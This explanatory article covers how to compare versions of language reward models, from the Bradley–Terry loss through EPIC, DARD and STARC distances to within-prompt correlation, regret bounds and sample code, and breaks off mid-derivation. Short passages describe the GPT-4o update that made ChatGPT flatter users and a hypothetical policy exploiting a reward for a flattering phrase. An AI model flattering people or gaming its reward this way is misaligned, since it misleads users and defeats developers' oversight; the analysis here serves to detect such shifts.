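# Comparing reward models across versions: which similarity measures are meaningful and how to compute them

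## What is a reward model, and what can be compared between two versions?

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score, which should be higher for responses that people would prefer. Developers use the scores to train another language model, the policy, or to pick the best of several of its responses. Reward models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, annotators compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy then learns to write responses that score well.

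Developers often retrain reward models because new comparisons come in, the policy changes, or a better base model appears. Each retraining produces a new version, meaning another model for the same job. It is easy to compute a measure of how much two versions differ that looks precise but is meaningless. Whether a measure is meaningful depends on how a reward model works internally.

### From text to a score

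Most reward models share one design, which Lambert shows in a few lines of code in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The developer starts with a language model and removes its last layer, which would turn the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). The developer then adds a reward head, a linear layer with a single output, on top of the remaining layers, which are called the backbone.

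To score a response, the backbone processes the prompt and response together and produces one vector per token. The code keeps only the vector at the last real token, after the backbone's final normalisation. This vector is the hidden state, h. The choice of the last token has a simple reason, which *You Only Judge Once* (2026) gives: each position in such a model has access only to the text before it, so only the last one can gather information from the whole response. The head then computes

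$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

where w is a vector as long as h and b is a single number. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for looking inside reward models, treats w as the natural axis for every question about them, and its usual name is the reward direction. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, one of the open models that Nadaf examined, w and h have 4,096 entries each.

For example, suppose the hidden state has only two entries, with w = (3, 4) and b = −9. A response with hidden state (1, 2) scores 3 + 8 − 9 = 2, and a response with hidden state (2, 1) scores 6 + 4 − 9 = 1.

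Training usually changes both the head and the backbone. *CRISP* (2026), for instance, adds a randomly initialized head to each of two Qwen3 models (0.6 and 4 billion parameters) and trains head and backbone together. As a result, w is fitted to the hidden states of its own training run.

Some reward models have no single direction. *You Only Judge Once* passes h through a small two-layer network, so the score is no longer a linear function of h. ArmoRM has 19 linear outputs for separate objectives and mixes them with weights that depend on the prompt. Nadaf uses the mean of the 19 directions when a single direction is needed. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the linear head with implicit reward models, which compute the reward from the probability that a language model gives to the response, relative to the probability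 that a reference model gives it. A generative judge is a language model that gives its verdict as text or as the probability of a word such as "Yes". It has no linear head, so a developer can compare two generative judges only by their outputs.

### What the training loss can see

The training data consist of a prompt x, a response y_c that annotators chose and a response y_r that they rejected. The standard loss goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Their model turns the gap between two scores into a probability that the chosen response wins:

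$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where r(x, y) is the score. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

In the toy model the gap is 1, so the predicted probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Now change b from −9 to 91. The scores become 102 and 101, while the gap, the probability and the loss stay exactly where they were. For a linear head one line of algebra shows why:

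$$(w \cdot h_c + b) - (w \cdot h_r + b) = w \cdot (h_c - h_r)$$

Since b drops out, the loss does not favor any value of b. A prompt offset, an amount that a model adds to the score of every response to one prompt, also cancels, even if the amount varies from prompt to prompt. No pair in the data compares responses to different prompts, so nothing in training makes scores comparable across prompts.

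The free constant has practical effects. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers of Meta's social chat models wanted to find difficult prompts by looking for low average scores. It reports that longer conversations received systematically lower scores whatever their difficulty, and that the method over-represented role-play and romantic prompts fourfold. InstructGPT's developers fixed the constant by convention before reinforcement learning, setting the bias so that human-written demonstrations scored 0 on average (OpenAI, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

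After training, developers use the score in one of two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns to maximise the score minus β times a KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of chat models, gives β as 0.01 or 0.005, depending on model size. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used n = 16 in its tests of 113 reward models.

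### How a new version arises

The smallest possible change is a new head on a frozen backbone. Every text still produces the same h, and only w and b are new. Some published models come close to this. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) describes URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, whose makers added heads for uncertainty and for separate attributes to version 0.1 of the Skywork model. They also fine-tuned the model, so its backbone was not frozen.

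A developer can also retrain from the same starting checkpoint on different data. Skywork's developers made version 0.2 this way, after removing contaminated examples from the training set of version 0.1. For *Llama 2*, annotators delivered new comparisons every week, and the developers trained successive reward models on the accumulated data. Nie and colleagues name each version after the cutoff date of its training data. They trained RM_240923 on all data up to 23 September 2024 and RM_241229 on all data up to 29 December, starting both from Llama 3.1 70B.

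Even with identical data, training with a new random seed gives a new version, because the seed typically sets the head's starting weights and the order of the examples. The disagreement between two runs that differ only in seed is the retraining baseline. If a change in the data moves the scores by no more than this baseline, it has no detectable effect.

Replacing the base model with another of the same size is a larger change. In the Skywork V2 series, the version built on Llama 3.1 8B scores 84.1 on RewardBench 2, and the version built on Qwen3 8B scores 78.4. On most of that benchmark, the model must pick the one correct response out of four. The choice of base model can also matter more than its size. Among the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, those built on Qwen 2.5 7B judged mathematics better than even the 70-billion-parameter ones.

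Finally, the architecture may change. The backbone may be larger, as with the two sizes in *CRISP*, which usually changes the length of h and w. The head may also change from linear to nonlinear.

### Why developers compare versions

One reason to compare two versions is that retraining the policy takes a long time. For the largest *Llama 2* model, each iteration of reinforcement learning took about 330 seconds and a run had between 200 and 400 iterations, so a run lasted roughly 18 to 37 hours, not counting later evaluation. If the new reward model would change the policy in the same way as the old one, a developer can skip the retraining.

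A score threshold chosen for one version may not suit the next. Nie and colleagues add a response to their fine-tuning data only if its score reaches a fixed value. *Llama 2* marks a response as potentially unsafe if its safety score, after passing through the logistic function σ, is below 0.15. This cut-off had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 on Meta's safety test set. Suppose a retrained model adds 1 to every raw score, which leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged. A response that used to score exactly 0.15 would now score 0.32 and pass, although the model's preferences are the same.

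Developers also want to know whether new data changed what the model rewards. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and validate their doubts and anger. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had seemed beneficial individually, and the offline evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI began to roll the update back three days after release. Comparing two reward models might not have caught this problem, because the change was in a mix of signals, but developers would like to detect such shifts before the policy learns from them.

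Measuring how much two versions differ requires comparing them with each other, because accuracy on a test set, which developers most often report, only limits how much they could disagree. On the September batch of static chat comparisons, where annotators judge the last response in a finished conversation, RM_240923 is right 72.5% of the time and RM_241229 is right 74.2% of the time. The two could be wrong about mostly the same pairs or entirely different ones, so they could disagree on anything from 1.7% to 53.3% of the pairs. On the December batch, the accuracies are 57.5% and 74.2%, so the versions must disagree on at least one pair in six.

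### Scores, directions and representations

A developer can compare the scores that two versions give to the same responses, the reward directions w in their heads, or their internal representations (the hidden states h for the same texts). Comparing representations can show, for example, whether responses that lie close together in one version also do so in the other.

For scores the usual measure is the Pearson correlation. Write A_i and B_i for the scores that versions A and B give to response i, and put a bar over a letter for the mean:

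$$\mathrm{corr}(A,B) = \frac{\sum_i (A_i - \bar A)(B_i - \bar B)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (A_i - \bar A)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (B_i - \bar B)^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1, and it equals 1 when plotting one set of scores against the other gives a rising straight line. Suppose A scores four responses to one prompt 0, 1, 2 and 5, and B scores them 1, 2, 4 and 3. The deviations from the mean are (−2, −1, 0, 3) for A and (−1.5, −0.5, 1.5, 0.5) for B. The numerator is 5 and the denominator is √14 · √5 ≈ 8.37, so the correlation is about 0.60.

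Rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores. Spearman's ρ is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. The ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 for A and 1, 2, 4, 3 for B, so ρ = 0.80. Kendall's τ is calculated from pairs of responses. The two versions order five of the six pairs the same way and one differently, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. If A had scored the last response 500 instead of 5, both rank correlations would be unchanged, but the Pearson correlation of the scores would fall to 0.26.

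Changing the units of either version's scores does not change any of these figures. This is useful because the models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), which compares reward models by Kendall's τ, differ markedly in the scale and range of their scores. However, despite the rank correlation of 0.80, best-of-4 selection would pick the fourth response under A and the third under B.

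For directions the obvious measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(w_1, w_2) = \frac{w_1 \cdot w_2}{\lVert w_1 \rVert \, \lVert w_2 \rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Two directions with a high cosine can still rank a particular pair of responses differently. For example, the toy direction (3, 4) and a second direction (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and each has length 5, so their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. With b = −9 as before, the first direction scores the two earlier responses 2 and 1, and the second scores them 1 and 2.

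Both toy directions are applied to the same hidden states, so comparing them is a within-model comparison. The same is true of comparing two heads on the same frozen backbone, or ArmoRM's 19 objectives with each other. In an across-model comparison, the directions or scores come from different backbones. All the other kinds of version, including a rerun with a new seed, call for an across-model comparison because training has changed the backbone as well as the head.

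The reward direction w is a list of weights on coordinates, and each backbone has its own coordinate system, or basis. The cosine between two models' reward directions is meaningful only if the models share a basis, so that the same coordinates represent the same thing in both. Scores don't depend on the basis, so a developer can correlate them across any two backbones.

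## Which differences between two reward models leave behaviour unchanged?

Two versions of a reward model can give different scores to every response and still produce the same policy. A useful measure should then show no difference between them. Whether a change is harmless depends partly on how the developer uses the score. Some changes that don't affect best-of-n selection do affect reinforcement learning.

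### Offsets and scale

Take version A and make a new version B from it:

$$B(x,y) = \lambda\,A(x,y) + c(x), \qquad \lambda > 0$$

The term c(x) is a prompt offset, and λ multiplies every score. For any one prompt, B ranks the responses exactly as A does, so best-of-n selection keeps the same response. The policy that maximises the average score without any penalty is also the same, because the offsets add the same amount to every policy's average and λ multiplies every average by the same factor.

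With a KL penalty the offset is still harmless, but the scale is not. The policy that maximises the score minus β times the KL divergence from a starting policy π₀ has a known form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to 1. Adding c(x) to the score multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same number, which cancels. Multiplying the score by λ has the same effect as dividing β by λ. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, equally likely at the start, with scores 2 and 1, and β = 0.5. The trained policy gives the better response with probability 0.88. If a new version doubles both scores, the probability rises to 0.98, although the two versions agree about everything except units.

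Unlike the offset, the size of λ depends on the training data, because a larger gap between two scores means a more confident prediction under the Bradley–Terry model. A version trained on more consistent annotations will therefore tend to have more widely spread scores. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) shows that if a reward model gets the gap between two responses' scores wrong by at most ε, the resulting error in the logarithm of their probability ratio is at most ε/β. At β = 0.01, one of Meta's two settings for *Llama 2*, an error of 0.05 in the gap could change the ratio by a factor of e⁵, or about 150.

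Correlations don't change with λ, so a developer should report the scale separately, as the ratio of the two versions' standard deviations within prompts. In the earlier example, A scored four responses 0, 1, 2 and 5, and B scored them 1, 2, 4 and 3. The standard deviations are 1.87 and 1.12, so B's is 0.60 times A's. To keep roughly the same pressure on the policy when replacing A with B, the developer should multiply β by 0.60. If the training code standardises scores first, the difference in scale disappears and β needs no correction.

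A transformation can also preserve every ranking but change the relative gaps between scores, as squaring non-negative scores does. Best-of-n selection is unaffected, but a policy is a probability distribution over responses, and the transformation can change which policy has the higher average score. Suppose three responses score 0, 1.1 and 2. A policy that always gives the middle one averages 1.1 and beats a policy that mixes the other two equally, which averages 1. After squaring, the averages are 1.21 and 2, and the mixture wins. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, cite the classical result that, for a single choice from a finite set, two scoring functions rank all probability mixtures the same way only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Rank correlations therefore miss some differences that can matter for reinforcement learning. The Pearson correlation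 ignores only the scale and one overall constant, so it still needs a correction for prompt offsets.

### EPIC: removing reward that cannot affect the optimal policy

Work on this problem began in ordinary reinforcement learning, where agents take many actions in a row. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes three distances for comparing rewards directly: EPIC, DARD and STARC. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced the oldest of these, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison).

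Before EPIC, researchers usually judged a learned reward by training a policy on it and examining the policy's behaviour. This takes a lot of compute, and bad behaviour may come from the training algorithm rather than the reward. The policy can also behave well when the learned reward is wrong. Suppose a user prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and outcome 2 to outcome 3, but the learned reward ranks outcome 1 first and outcome 3 above outcome 2. The agent goes to outcome 1, so the error doesn't affect its behaviour until outcome 1 becomes unavailable.

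In this setting an agent in state s takes action a, arrives in state s′ and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). It tries to maximise its return, the sum of its rewards, in which a discount γ between 0 and 1 multiplies each later reward by one more factor of γ. Now choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to every reward. This is potential shaping. Designers use it to give an agent hints along the way, for example a little reward for each step towards a goal. Over a trajectory from s₀ to s_T the additions telescope: each state's potential enters once with a plus and once with a minus, and only γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. Over a long trajectory the first term vanishes if γ is below 1, and the second depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore cannot change which policy is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved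 in 1999 that it is also the only kind of addition that is safe whatever the environment does. Gleave and colleagues accordingly call two rewards equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other plus potential shaping.

EPIC removes the shaping first and then computes a correlation. The first step replaces R with the canonically shaped reward:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

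Here S and S′ are random states and A is a random action, all independent. The term R(s, A, S′) estimates the average reward for leaving s. That average includes −Φ(s), so subtracting the term removes the potential at s. The term γR(s′, A, S′) does the same for s′, and the last term removes a constant.

An example with two states and one action shows the cancellation. Let the true reward be 0 everywhere, γ = 0.5, Φ(1) = 0 and Φ(2) = 4. Shaping gives rewards of 0 for staying in state 1, 2 for moving from 1 to 2, −4 for moving back and −2 for staying in 2. For the move from 1 to 2, with both states equally likely, the formula gives 2 + 0.5·(−3) − 1 − 0.5·(−1) = 0, which is the true reward.

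The second step takes the correlation ρ of the two canonical rewards over some set of transitions, which Gleave and colleagues call the coverage distribution, and turns it into the Pearson distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance D is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. A correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1. Two different rewards can have distance 0, so D is a pseudometric. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out that this property makes it suitable for identifying equivalent rewards with different numerical values.

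Converting ρ to D helps when comparing a series of versions, because D satisfies the triangle inequality. If each of two successive retrainings moves the reward by a distance of 0.1, the first and third versions are at most 0.2 apart, so their correlation is at least 0.92. This bound holds only if all three comparisons use the same coverage distribution.

The main theorem limits how much an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward. Write G_A(π) for the return that policy π earns under reward R_A, and π_A and π_B for the policies that are optimal under the two rewards. Then

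$$G_A(\pi_A) - G_A(\pi_B) \;\le\; \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A \rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

The left side is the regret. On the right, ‖R_A‖₂ is the root-mean-square reward and K is the coverage constant. At every time step, each transition is at most K times as likely under either optimal policy as under the coverage distribution. If an optimal policy can make a transition that has zero probability under the coverage distribution, no finite K exists and the theorem gives no guarantee.

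The constants in the bound are large. With γ = 0.99, the value in Gleave and colleagues' experiments, and the ideal K = 1, a distance of 0.05 limits the regret to 80 times the root-mean-square reward of a single step. An agent that collected that reward at every step would earn a return of 100 times that reward. The theorem is more useful for showing that, with fixed coverage, regret goes to zero as the distance does.

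### Mirage, a reward that looks right

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in PointMaze, a simulated task in which a point must get round a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards by direct regression on the true reward, by preference comparison (as in language reward models), and by two variants of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. They also wrote a reward by hand, Mirage, to break their own method. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one "mirage" state, where it is higher than at the goal.

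They computed each reward's distance from the true one on transitions from a policy that acts at random, an expert policy, and a mixture that switches between the two during an episode. They also trained policies on each reward and measured their return under the true reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. Policies trained on the true reward had returns of −5.2 in the original maze and −6.6 in the changed one.

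| Reward | EPIC distance, random | EPIC distance, expert | EPIC distance, mixture | True return, original maze | True return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
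| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distances predicted policy quality well for the four learned rewards. In both mazes, the two rewards with small distances produced near-expert policies and the two with large distances produced bad ones. The choice of coverage distribution never changed the order of the distances.

Mirage is the exception. On the random policy's transitions it is closer to the true reward than the regression model is, with a correlation of 0.9994, and on the expert's transitions the correlation is 1 to eight decimal places. Yet a policy trained on it does about as badly as any in the table, because maximising Mirage means going straight to the mirage state, far away behind the wall. The random policy rarely reaches that state, and the expert has no reason to go there. Only the mixture, which gets round the wall and then wanders, visits it often enough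 to lower the correlation substantially, to 0.68.

The one warning sign was the wide 95% confidence interval for Mirage under the random policy, which ran from 0.003 to 0.035. For the learned rewards, the interval stayed within 1% of the mean. Rare but large disagreements make an estimate unstable. There was no such warning sign with the expert's transitions, because even the upper end of the interval was below 0.0001.

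Poor coverage can also make a good reward look bad. When Gleave and colleagues confined the random policy to a tiny square away from the goal, the regression model's distance from the true reward rose from 0.036 to 0.705, about the distance expected for an unrelated reward. The true reward presumably varies so little inside the square that small errors dominate the correlation. A developer who compares two language reward models on nearly identical responses should expect the same effect.

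### DARD and STARC: using the environment

EPIC samples the states S and S′ independently, so its canonical reward depends on transitions that can never happen, such as a robot crossing a room in one time step. Gleave and colleagues intended this, since a transition that is impossible in one environment may be possible in another. But a learned reward has had no training data for such transitions, so its output on them can be anything.

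Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed a fix, DARD. It uses a model of the environment to choose the next states:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

Now S′ is a state the agent could reach from s by taking action A, and S″ is one it could reach from s′. Shaping still cancels. The last term can still combine states that do not follow each other, but they are at least close together.

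Wulfe and colleagues' clearest evidence comes from a task in which an agent has to reach a goal among bouncing balls. A policy trained on a regression reward model earned a return of 12.0, compared with 9.6 for one trained on the unshaped true reward. On the random policy's transitions, this model's distance from the true reward was 0.690 under EPIC and 0.028 under DARD. When they trained the same kind of model on scrambled transitions like those EPIC needs, its EPIC distance was only 0.014, so the scrambled inputs caused the first model's large EPIC distance. In a second task, with a robot arm, EPIC rated a preference model slightly closer to the true reward than a regression model (0.165 against 0.182), although the preference model's policy earned 32.8 and the regression model's earned 82.3. DARD ranked the two correctly (0.064 against 0.050), but its distances don't show how large the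 difference in return was. DARD also becomes sensitive to noise where all nearby transitions have similar rewards.

STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison, goes further in tying the comparison to one environment. Skalse and colleagues, whose co-authors include Gleave, want two rewards to have distance 0 exactly when they rank all policies the same way, and not only when they share an optimal policy. In a fixed environment this requires ignoring one more kind of change. If an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, rewards of 2 and 0 for those states are as good as a reward of 1 for both. Their main recipe is Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL):

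$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big]$$

where τ gives the probabilities of the next state and V^π(s) is the return that some fixed policy π expects from state s. The policy can be any policy, for instance a random one. One then divides c(R) by its norm, to remove scale, and measures the distance d between the two results.

Let J_A(π) be the expected return of π under reward A. Skalse and colleagues prove that there is a constant U such that, whenever reward B rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁,

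$$J_A(\pi_1) - J_A(\pi_2) \;\le\; U\,\big(\max_\pi J_A(\pi) - \min_\pi J_A(\pi)\big)\, d(A,B)$$

There is also a lower bound. For some positive constant L and any two rewards, there are policies π₁ and π₂, again with B favouring π₂ or indifferent, for which the loss is at least the same expression with L in place of U. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low regret. Any other distance that satisfies both bounds differs from STARC by at most bounded factors.

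EPIC has neither property in this sense. Its regret bound is proportional to the root-mean-square reward, which can be huge even when all policies earn nearly the same return, for example because the reward varies wildly over transitions that never occur. A loss in return that is small relative to ‖R_A‖₂ may then be most of the possible gain. Two rewards can also have a positive EPIC distance but rank all policies identically. Gleave and colleagues had accepted that no distance can give a lower bound in every environment, since regret is always zero in environments where actions have no effect. STARC gets its lower bound by fixing the environment. Skalse and colleagues note that DARD has no proven regret bound and that impossible transitions can still influence it.

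In experiments on 49,152 pairs of random rewards, in small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the VAL distance. Replacing the usual Euclidean norm with a sum of absolute values raised VAL's correlation to 0.873. The norm can matter more than the canonicalisation. With one choice based on maximum values, EPIC's correlation fell to 0.052. Distances are harder to estimate in a larger, continuous environment. In the robot-arm task, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the real distance is 0. The estimate for the negative of the true reward was 1.71, and two other rewards fell in between in the expected order.

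Recent papers still use EPIC. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning vision-language reward models reduced their EPIC distance from the true reward in every environment tested. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods that have language models write and revise rewards for simulated robots, cites an analysis of EPIC distances as further evidence that later revisions mainly tune coefficients and seldom change a reward's structure. A large EPIC distance is harder to interpret than a small one, because the regret bound limits the loss in performance when two rewards are close, but a distant reward can still train a good policy.

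### One prompt, one response

A language model that answers a single prompt takes only one action, if one counts the whole response as the action. The prompt is the state, nothing happens afterwards, and the discount is 0. Potential shaping then shrinks to −Φ(x), which is a prompt offset. In EPIC's formula every term with γ disappears, and what is left is the score minus the prompt's mean score:

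$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{Y}\big[r(x,Y)\big]$$

EPIC draws the random action independently of the state, so Y would be a response to some other prompt, such as a recipe in reply to a question about tax. This is the same problem as in the jumping robot example. Drawing Y from a policy μ that responds to x is better, and the offset still cancels because it is the same for every response to x.

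With this change, EPIC, DARD and STARC no longer disagree. DARD's formula at γ = 0 leaves the same subtraction, and in VAL the value V^μ(x) is the average score of μ's responses to x. The correlation between the two versions' scores after this subtraction is the within-prompt correlation ρ, and the distance between the versions is √((1−ρ)/2). The full formulas matter again if a reward model scores each step of a response, because potentials could then move reward from one step to another.

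Skipping the subtraction can make two models with opposite preferences look similar. Suppose A scores two responses to one prompt 1 and 2, and two responses to another prompt 11 and 12. B scores the first pair 2 and 1, and the second pair 12 and 11. The ordinary correlation over all four responses is 0.98, but B reverses A's preference on both prompts, so the within-prompt correlation is −1.

The within-prompt correlation ρ also falls when the scale of B relative to A varies between prompts, even though this doesn't affect best-of-n selection. If B equals A on half of the prompts and 3A on the other half, both models rank the responses to each prompt identically, yet ρ is only 0.89 (assuming that A's scores have the same spread on every prompt). The lower value is appropriate for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because B would push the policy three times as hard as A on half of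 the prompts.

### How much can a high correlation guarantee?

STARC's bounds hold for a finite set of responses, but the constants may be useless for text. A norm weighted by how often responses occur gives almost no weight to a very rare response, but a policy can learn to produce that response every time. A bound with a coverage constant is more informative. The following version for language models is not in any of the papers above, and is derived here by adapting Gleave and colleagues' proof.

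Subtract each prompt's mean from both versions' scores and divide by the overall standard deviation, so that Ã and B̃ both have mean 0 and variance 1 when the responses come from μ. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(\tilde A - \tilde B)^2\big] = 1 + 1 - 2\rho = 2(1-\rho)$$

Let π_A and π_B be the policies that result from using each version. Two conditions are necessary. Judged by B, π_B must do at least as well as π_A, which is what it means to have optimised B. And neither policy may give any response more than K times the probability that μ gives it. The regret under A splits into three parts:

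$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_A}[\tilde A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_B}[\tilde A] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_A}[\tilde A - \tilde B] + \big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_A}[\tilde B] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_B}[\tilde B]\big) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_B}[\tilde B - \tilde A]$$

The part in round brackets is zero or negative by the first condition. Each of the other two is an average difference between the versions, and an average is never larger than the root of the average square. Switching from π_A or π_B to μ inside that root costs at most a factor K:

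$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big|\tilde A - \tilde B\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[(\tilde A - \tilde B)^2\big]} \;\le\; \sqrt{K \cdot 2(1-\rho)}$$

Adding the two parts gives

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; 2\sqrt{K}\,\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

in standard deviations of A's within-prompt scores. This equals 4√K times the Pearson distance. For standardised rewards at γ = 0, Gleave and colleagues' proof has 4K at the same point, and taking the root before switching distributions is what turns K into √K.

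Best-of-n selection satisfies both conditions with K = n. A response can be selected only if it is among the n samples, so selection can make it at most n times as likely as before. When A and B score the same n samples, the response selected using B scores at least as high under B as the response selected using A.

For best-of-16 with ρ = 0.98, which most people would call excellent agreement, the bound is 2 · 4 · 0.2 = 1.6 standard deviations. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 responses is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the bound allows a loss of nearly all the gain from selection. To guarantee a loss of at most a tenth of the gain, the correlation would have to be about 0.9998.

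The bound is loose, partly because best-of-16 makes only the very best responses 16 times as likely. The average squared probability ratio is n²/(2n − 1) ≈ 8.3 for continuous scores. Using this average and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the difference between the two policies lowers the bound to 0.81, which is still almost half of the gain. If the two versions' scores are jointly normal, the actual loss is only about 0.035. The gap between 0.035 and 0.81 arises because a correlation doesn't determine whether the disagreement is spread evenly over all responses or concentrated in a few that one version scores very highly.

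A language-model counterpart of Mirage shows why K matters. Suppose B agrees with A except that it adds five standard deviations to any response containing a certain flattering phrase, which A ignores and which occurs in one response in a thousand. The within-prompt correlation is 0.988. In best-of-16 selection, only 1.6% of the 16-response samples contain the phrase, so the average loss is tiny. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. A policy trained on B can learn to use the phrase every time, making those responses a thousand times as likely as before. With K = 1,000, the bound is about 10 standard deviations, which is too loose to rule anything out.

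## How is the correlation between two versions computed?

To compute the within-prompt correlation, a developer needs several responses to each of a few hundred prompts, and both versions' scores for every response. The calculation takes a dozen lines of code. It is harder to decide how low the correlation must be before it indicates a meaningful difference between the versions, because two training runs of the same recipe also produce models whose scores aren't perfectly correlated.

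### The procedure

1. Fix the prompts. They should resemble the prompts the reward model will face in use, and the list should stay the same for later comparisons.
2. Sample several responses to each prompt, say eight, from one policy. Name the policy alongside the result, because the correlation depends on it.
3. Score every response with both versions, each under its own chat template (the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's).
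4. From each score, subtract the mean of that version's scores for the same prompt. This removes the prompt offsets, as EPIC does.
5. Compute the Pearson correlation of the centred scores, the average rank correlation within prompts, and the share of response pairs that both versions order alike. Record the ratio of the standard deviations too.
6. Draw prompts at random with replacement, keeping all the responses to a prompt together, and repeat step 5. The middle 95% of a few thousand such results is the bootstrap interval.

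```
for x in prompts:
    Y = [policy.sample(x) for _ in range(8)]
    a[x] = array([A.score(A.template(x, y)) for y in Y])
    b[x] = array([B.score(B.template(x, y)) for y in Y])

def compare(P):
    da = concat([a[x] - mean(a[x]) for x in P])
    db = concat([b[x] - mean(b[x]) for x in P])
    pearson = sum(da*db) / sqrt(sum(da**2) * sum(db**2))
    rank    = mean([spearman(a[x], b[x]) for x in P])
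    pairs   = mean([share_same_order(a[x], b[x]) for x in P])
    scale   = sqrt(sum(db**2) / sum(da**2))
    return pearson, rank, pairs, scale

result   = compare(prompts)
interval = percentiles([compare(resample(prompts))
                        for _ in range(2000)], 2.5, 97.5)
```

Using eight responses per prompt is a compromise between the number of comparisons and the number of prompts. Two responses would be enough in principle, because subtracting a mean estimated from n responses shrinks the covariance and both variances by the same factor, (n − 1)/n, which cancels in the correlation. But each prompt would then contribute only one independent comparison. A budget of 4,000 responses gives 3,500 comparisons with eight responses to each of 500 prompts, but only 2,000 with two responses to each of 2,000 prompts. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) used even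 more responses per prompt, comparing the members of its reward-model ensembles by Kendall's τ on 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. This measures agreement on each prompt very precisely but covers few topics.

The code computes one Pearson correlation over all the centred scores. Averaging per-prompt Pearson correlations instead would give as much weight to prompts with nearly tied responses, where the correlation is mostly noise, as to prompts with clear differences. The rank correlation has this weakness, which is one reason to report both.

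### Why pooling prompts misleads

It is tempting to skip step 4 and correlate all the raw scores at once. Let b_A and b_B be the shares of each version's score variance that lie between prompts. The pooled correlation is then

$$\rho_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{b_A b_B}\;\rho_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{(1-b_A)(1-b_B)}\;\rho_{\text{within}}$$

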